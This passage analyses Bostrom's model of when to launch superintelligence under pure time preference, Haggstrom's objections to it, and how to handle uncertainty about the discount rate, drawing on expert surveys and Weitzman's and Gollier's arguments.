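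A higher δ makes people wait longer here, whereas in the earlier formula it made waiting harder to justify. In that formula, life gets better on the day of the launch, so a delay postpones the improvement. Here, a successful launch adds centuries to the end of people's lives, which an impatient person values little, while a failed launch takes away the next few decades.

Bostrom points out that the effect of δ can change direction if superintelligence also makes life better. His formulas show where this happens. A higher δ shortens the best wait if life after the launch is better than life now by a factor of more than

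1 + (m₀ − m₁)/r

This threshold does not depend on δ. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, life has to be only 1.23 times as good for impatience to favour an earlier launch. If it removes 1 percent a year, life has to be 3.4 times as good.

### What drives the results

The acceptable level of risk depends most on the gain in lifespan. Without discounting, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 percent to 33 percent if superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's life instead of 1,360.

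The results also assume that nothing else will extend life much. Bostrom tests the case where medicine lowers death rates as much as AI would, but before the launch. In one scenario with an initial risk of 80 percent, a δ of 3 percent and life twice as good after the launch, the best pause grows from about 6 years to 18. He finds that lower rates of pure time preference lengthen such pauses further, because people who expect to live for centuries have time to wait for the risk to fall.

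He also doubts that safety work will proceed at a steady pace. Researchers may learn much faster once they can test the actual system, and then run out of easy improvements. In one of his scenarios, the finished system already exists, and safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months, 25 percent a year for the following year, and much more slowly after that. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that they should move quickly towards a working system and then pause briefly before using it widely.

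All of this assumes a constant δ, which keeps the plan consistent. After a year of waiting, the risk is lower and the formula gives a wait one year shorter. People whose impatience is much stronger for immediate events may instead postpone the launch each time the date arrives. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off.

People's interests in when to launch also conflict, which an average doesn't show. Someone who is old or seriously ill has little time to wait for a safer launch, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait longer. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would probably favour an earlier launch.

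### Criticism of counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects most strongly to Bostrom counting only people now alive. Haggstrom is a mathematician who has written about AI risk for years and credits Bostrom as a major influence. He finds the restriction very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work emphasised the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He also accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey", in which a writer promotes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. If readers take the paper as advice to hurry, Bostrom can answer that he only worked out what one moral view implies.

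Bostrom states the restriction in the paper's subtitle and text, and writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In an online discussion of the paper, where other readers raised similar objections, he said that he would not defend this moral view as correct or as his overall position. He thinks it could be one component of a more complicated view, and that it is useful to study the components separately. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally, since they spend much more on current services than on nuclear waste or climate change. He conceded that people might quote the paper misleadingly.

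To see how much the restriction matters, we can adapt Bostrom's formulas to humanity as a whole. He had planned to study that case but set it aside. A population that stays constant forever is like a single person who never dies, so we can set both death rates to zero. Longer lives then add nothing to the total, because people who live longer take the places of others who would have been born later. Only better lives count as a gain. The table shows the best wait when the initial risk is 50 percent and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year.

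| Whose welfare counts | Life after the launch | δ = 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living people only | Longer but no better | 9.4 years | 10.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Living people only | Longer and twice as good | 9.1 years | 8.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Living people only | Longer and ten times as good | 8.9 years | 6.9 years | 4.1 years |
| All generations | No better | never launch | never launch | never launch |
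| All generations | Twice as good | 44 years | 23 years | 14 years |
| All generations | Ten times as good | 39 years | 18 years | 9 years |

Haggstrom is right that counting only living people greatly affects the result. If later generations count, the best wait is two to five times as long in the cases where AI makes life better, and there is no reason to launch at all if AI only makes life longer. The choice of δ also matters much more, since varying it between 0.1 and 3 percent changes the best wait by about thirty years, compared with at most about five when only living people count.

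Haggstrom next objects that the paper measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He guesses that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would not name even 1 percent but would dismiss the question as crazy. Bostrom considers one such preference, people's concern for their families. He argues that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. Haggstrom replies that this leaves out anyone who cares about people not yet born, as he does.

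He also notes that in some cases in Bostrom's tables, an immediate launch is best even at a 95 percent risk of extinction. This happens only when there is no discounting and safety work makes no progress. At a δ of 3 percent, with life longer but no better and still no safety progress, even a 50 percent risk is too high for an immediate launch. In the online discussion, Bostrom said that he did not mean his simplest model to show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable.

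Haggstrom's last objection would apply even if the calculations were right. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Bostrom's comments online suggest that he expects the process that decides the outcome to be neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, and that he is more interested in how the people involved should try to influence it.

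## When the right rate is uncertain

People who know the arguments well still disagree about δ. A government deciding on a safety programme can't wait for them to agree, so it needs a way to decide without knowing the right rate.

### What economists and philosophers recommend

In 2014, Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 economists who had published on discounting. More than 200 replied, and 180 recommended a value of δ for public projects with effects lasting more than a century. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5 percent, the mean was 1.1 percent and the highest was 8 percent. Thirty-eight percent of those 180 economists chose a rate between zero and 0.1 percent.

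Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, asked philosophers the same questions in 2016 and 2017. They found only 46 with relevant publications. Of these, 29 took part, but many didn't want to reduce the matter to a number, and only 14 gave a value for δ. Nine of the 14 (64 percent) chose zero, compared with 25 percent of the economists. The philosophers' mean was still 0.9 percent, so the other five must have averaged about 2.5 percent.

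| Group and summary figure | δ | M | Break-even for 100 billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, most common answer | 0 | no finite value | any reduction |
| Economists, median | 0.5% | 7.2 | 1 in 237,000 |
| Economists, mean | 1.1% | 3.6 | 1 in 117,000 |
| Philosophers, median | 0 | no finite value | any reduction |
| Philosophers, median of the ten who also gave a value for η | 0.075% | 45 | 1 in 1.5 million |
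| Philosophers, mean | 0.9% | 4.2 | 1 in 139,000 |

The two groups agree much more closely on how to discount money. Most respondents in both accept a total discount rate of 2 percent. When Nesje and colleagues ran a climate model with each group's median values, the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 was 219 dollars for the philosophers and 227 for the economists. The results are close because the philosophers' lower δ and higher η offset each other, as in Nordhaus's two pairs. But only δ matters for extinction, so the philosophers' break-even probability is about a sixth of the economists'.

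Some answers reflected considerations other than pure time preference. One economist wanted δ to reflect "some catastrophic risk: 0.2% or so". Another recommended 1 percent mainly as a crude way of giving less weight to very long-run forecasts. As with Stern's 0.1 percent, adding an extinction hazard to such figures may count the same risk twice. One philosopher favoured a positive rate that falls to zero within a few generations. If humanity lasts forever, M has no finite value under that rate either.

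Newer work adds little about δ itself. *The discounting premium puzzle* also surveys economists, but on how to adjust discount rates for project risk. *Meta-emulation* (2025) compares the expert surveys with published estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more ton. It finds that the estimates assume more impatience than the experts recommend.

### Three averages

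Suppose we think the right rate is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 3 percent. We could average the rates, which gives 1.37 percent and an M of about 3.0. We could average the three break-even probabilities, which gives about 1 in 112,000 and corresponds to an M of 3.4. Or we could average the three values of M, which gives 13.1 and a break-even of 1 in 433,000.

The results differ because lowering δ by 0.9 points from 1 percent adds 30 to M, while raising it by 0.9 points subtracts only 1.6, and a calculation that uses the average rate leaves out this asymmetry.

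Someone who maximises expected value should average M across the possible rates, because the cost is the same at every rate and the benefit is proportional to M. Suppose a programme costs 100 billion dollars and lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 200,000. It is worth 28 billion dollars if the right rate is 3 percent, 64 billion at 1 percent and 558 billion at 0.1 percent. If the three rates are equally likely, the average is 217 billion, more than twice the cost, so they should pay for the programme. If they used the average rate or the average break-even instead, they would reject it.

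The lowest rate supplies 86 percent of that average. It can dominate even when we think it unlikely. With 10 percent credence in 0.1 percent and 90 percent in 3 percent, M is

0.1 × 33.8 + 0.9 × 1.7 = 4.9

and the first term supplies over two thirds of the total. A credence of about 5 percent in the lower rate is enough to double M from 1.7 to 3.4.

Climate economists have measured the same effect. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, used a survey of 79,273 people in 76 countries to estimate each person's δ and η. Using average preferences, they get a social cost of carbon of 5.4 dollars per ton. When they calculate the cost for each person and average the results, they get 30.5 dollars, or 5.6 times as much. Under other assumptions about damages, growth and preferences, the factor ranges from 2.7 to 195.

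These preferences aren't evidence about the right δ. The survey asked how willing people are to give something up today to benefit more later, and Dong and colleagues converted the answers into values of δ by matching their spread to the spread among economists in the 2014 survey. But the calculation does show how much difference it makes to average results instead of rates.

### Weitzman's argument and Gollier's reply

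In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman made the general case for averaging discount factors. He was concerned with the return on capital, which nobody can predict centuries ahead. If the return might be high or low, a dollar in the distant future has a different value today in each case, and its expected value today is the average over the cases.

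In the high-return cases, compound interest shrinks the present value of a distant dollar to almost nothing, so those cases soon stop contributing to the average. After a very long time, only the case with the lowest return still matters. The discount rate implied by the average therefore starts at the mean of the possible rates and falls towards the lowest.

In *Maximizing the expected net future value as an alternative strategy* (2003), the economist Christian Gollier reached the opposite conclusion from equally simple assumptions. He considers a project that is certain to return 1 percent a year for 200 years, while the capital market returns either zero or 5 percent a year with equal probability. A dollar put into the project grows to about 7 dollars. In the market, it either stays at 1 dollar or grows to about 17,000 dollars, so on average the market yields over a thousand times as much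 as the project.

The project is a poor investment by this test but a good one by Weitzman's. The present value of 7.30 dollars in 200 years is 7.30 dollars if the market returns nothing and almost zero if it returns 5 percent. The average is about 3.70 dollars, well above the dollar invested. Comparing expected future amounts instead of expected present values makes the highest possible return dominate, so the discount rate rises over time towards that return.

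The table applies both methods to the three values of δ, each with a credence of one third. For each date, it gives the yearly rate at which the combined weight of later welfare is falling.

| Years from now | Averaging as Weitzman does | Averaging as Gollier does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37% | 1.37% |
| 100 | 0.46% | 2.64% |
| 200 | 0.23% | 2.96% |
| 500 | 0.11% | 3.00% |

Gollier attributed the conflict to a difference in who bears the risk. Comparing expected future amounts assumes that the present generation invests a fixed sum and later people receive whatever it earns. Comparing expected present values assumes that the present generation guarantees later people a fixed sum and pays whatever that costs. He thought both methods were wrong because neither starts from people's actual preferences about risk.

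In *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, Gollier and Weitzman (2010) show that their earlier disagreement disappears when people plan their consumption optimally given the uncertainty. The long-run rate then falls towards its lowest possible value, as Weitzman had said.

### Does this apply to a moral question?

Gollier and Weitzman's joint result depends on features of interest rates that δ doesn't have. People can move money between dates by saving and borrowing, and they will eventually see what capital earns and adjust their spending. No market will ever reveal that the right δ was 0.1 percent, and nobody would gain or lose consumption if one did. So the result gives no reason to prefer Weitzman's average over Gollier's when the uncertainty is about ethics.

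In 1998, Weitzman listed the rate of pure time preference, δ, among the unknowns behind future interest rates, treating it as a fact about how patient people will be. In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting* (2011), he treated δ as uncertain in its own right. He put it "somewhere between zero and very roughly about 1 percent per year", added that nobody really knows, and averaged over degrees of belief in the possible values.

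Other writers average over people instead of over one person's beliefs. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* (2013) treats the averaged discount factor as the combined view of a population whose members disagree about the rate. On this reading, averaging shares influence among people. This doesn't require assuming that one of them is right, but it does require a reason to share influence in this way. Dong and colleagues borrow the phrase "dictatorship of the patient" for the very long run, when only the views of people with low rates still affect the result.

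Some philosophers think we should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, and maximise expected value across moral views. Others would act on the view they find most likely, or deny that moral uncertainty should affect what we do. Someone who is 90 percent confident that the right rate is 3 percent, and who acts on the most likely view, would use an M of 1.7 and ignore their remaining 10 percent credence in other rates.

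### The missing common unit

Averaging across moral views requires a common unit, and the choice of unit can determine the result. The average of 13.1 depends on the assumption that the present generation is worth the same on every view and that the views differ only in how much value later generations add.

We could equally assume that the whole future is worth the same on every view, and that the views differ about the present generation's share of that value. The share is 3 percent if δ is 0.1 percent, 26 percent if δ is 1 percent, and 59 percent if δ is 3 percent. The average share is 29 percent, which makes the whole future worth 3.4 present generations. Averaging the break-even probabilities gives the same result, so that method also maximises expected value, but with the value of the whole future as the unit.

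Weitzman's and Gollier's methods conflict for the same reason when we apply them to δ. If a year of life today counts as 1 on every view, the low rates dominate the average weight given to the distant future. If a year of life 500 years from now counts as 1 instead, a year today is worth 1.6 at a δ of 0.1 percent, 148 at 1 percent and 3.3 million at 3 percent, so the highest rate dominates the average.

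Fixing the value of the present generation makes sense because the programme's cost falls on people now living, and the 10 million dollars per life is a price for their lives. Someone who lowers δ from 3 percent to 0.1 percent would normally say that later people matter more than they had thought, not that people alive today matter less.

But this depends on why they discounted. People who give up Mogensen's discounting for kinship come to think that their contemporaries have less of a special claim on them, while distant strangers matter as much as before. That suggests holding the value of distant strangers fixed, which would give the high-rate views more influence. The right unit may therefore depend on the argument for discounting, even when different arguments support the same rate.

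### Any credence in a zero rate

If M is measured in present generations and humanity might last forever, even a tiny probability that the right rate is zero makes the average M infinite. A quarter of the economists in the 2014 survey chose zero, so the average multiplier across the survey is also infinite. If the future lasts a million years instead, the average is finite but at least 8,300, and the other three quarters of the responses hardly affect it.

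We can't avoid the problem just by denying that δ is exactly zero. *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest* shows what happens if the possible rates follow an exponential distribution, in which values near zero are the most likely. If the mean rate is m, the average discount factor after t years is

1/(1 + mt)

This falls so slowly that an endless future still has infinite value, although no single rate above zero gives an infinite sum.

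This infinity shrinks to a fairly small number if humanity lasts a finite time. When δ has a mean of 1.1 percent, the future is worth about 850 undiscounted years if humanity lasts a million years, and about 1,500 if it lasts a billion. A 1 percent credence that δ is exactly zero would contribute 10,000 years in the first case and 10 million in the second.

Weitzman's 2011 model makes the weaker assumption that the probability density of δ falls steadily to zero as δ approaches zero. A constant stream of welfare then has a finite average value. His result is still infinite because expected damage from warming keeps growing in his model. He notes that giving δ = 0 any positive probability would make the result trivial.

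He also warns against removing the infinity with a cut-off, such as ignoring everything after 200 years or every rate below 0.1 percent. A cut-off leaves "uncomfortably big numbers" whose size depends on where the analyst put it.

### Ways to limit the influence of low rates

The table compares several responses, using the break-even probability for the 100 billion dollars. The last column assumes that humanity lasts a million years.

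| Method | One third each in 0.1%, 1% and 3% | 10% credence in 0.1%, 90% in 3% | 1% credence in zero, 99% in 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with the present generation fixed at 1 | 1 in 433,000 | 1 in 162,000 | 1 in 11 million |
| Average with the whole future fixed at 1 | 1 in 112,000 | 1 in 61,000 | 1 in 56,000 |
| Present generation fixed at 1, M limited to 100 | 1 in 433,000 | 1 in 162,000 | 1 in 88,000 |
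| Vote weighted by credence | 1 in 127,000 | 1 in 56,000 | 1 in 56,000 |
| Range | 1 in 56,000 to 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 56,000 to 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 56,000 to 1 in 1.1 billion |

Fixing the value of the whole future prevents a zero rate from dominating the other views, but a 1 percent credence in zero then makes almost no difference, as the last column shows. Under this normalisation, a person who expects a million good years also has no more at stake than one who cares about little beyond the next century.

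A limit on M reflects the view that additional generations add less and less value, so the value of even an endless future is capped. The limit has no effect in the first two columns, where every M is well below 100, but it determines the break-even in the last. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 moves that break-even from 1 in 88,000 to 1 in 385,000, which is the kind of dependence Weitzman warned about. The limit is also a moral claim that we might doubt. Giving 10 percent credence to there being no limit moves the break-even from 1 in 88,000 to about 1 in 1.2 million.

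Extinction risk limits M in a way that doesn't depend on ethics. If other dangers pose a permanent extinction risk of one in six per century, M is only 18.8 at a zero rate, and a 1 percent credence in that rate barely changes the average M. But if there is a 10 percent chance that the danger passes after this century, the same credence raises the average from 1.6 to about 31. Whether the danger will pass is a factual question, so averaging over the possible answers is much less controversial than averaging over ethical views.

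Voting avoids the need for a common unit. Each value of δ gets votes in proportion to our credence in it, and those votes count for the programme if it is worthwhile at that rate. A programme that is worthwhile at one rate is also worthwhile at any lower rate, so the outcome depends on whether it is worthwhile at the median rate. The economists' median rate is 0.5 percent, which gives a break-even of 1 in 237,000. The result is the same whether we take the median of the rates, the multipliers or the break-evens.

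But voting ignores how much is at stake on each view. With 51 percent credence in a rate of 3 percent and 49 percent in a rate of 0.1 percent, the break-even is 1 in 56,000. Moving two points of credence from the higher rate to the lower one changes the break-even to 1 in 1.1 million. Voting can also give very different results from averaging when a minority holds extreme views. In Dong and colleagues' calculations, the median person's preferences imply a social cost of carbon of 7 dollars per ton, while the average across people is about 31.

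A range leaves the choice of method to the decision-maker. It is enough when a programme's likely effect lies outside the range. When the effect lies within it, the range alone doesn't show how many people hold each view.

An analyst can use the surveys to report what share of economists' answers would support a programme. If M, the multiplier on the present generation, is calculated for an endless future of constant size, at least half of the answers would support a 100-billion-dollar programme that lowers the risk by 1 in 237,000. If the programme lowers the risk by only 1 in 1.1 million, 38 percent would still support it.
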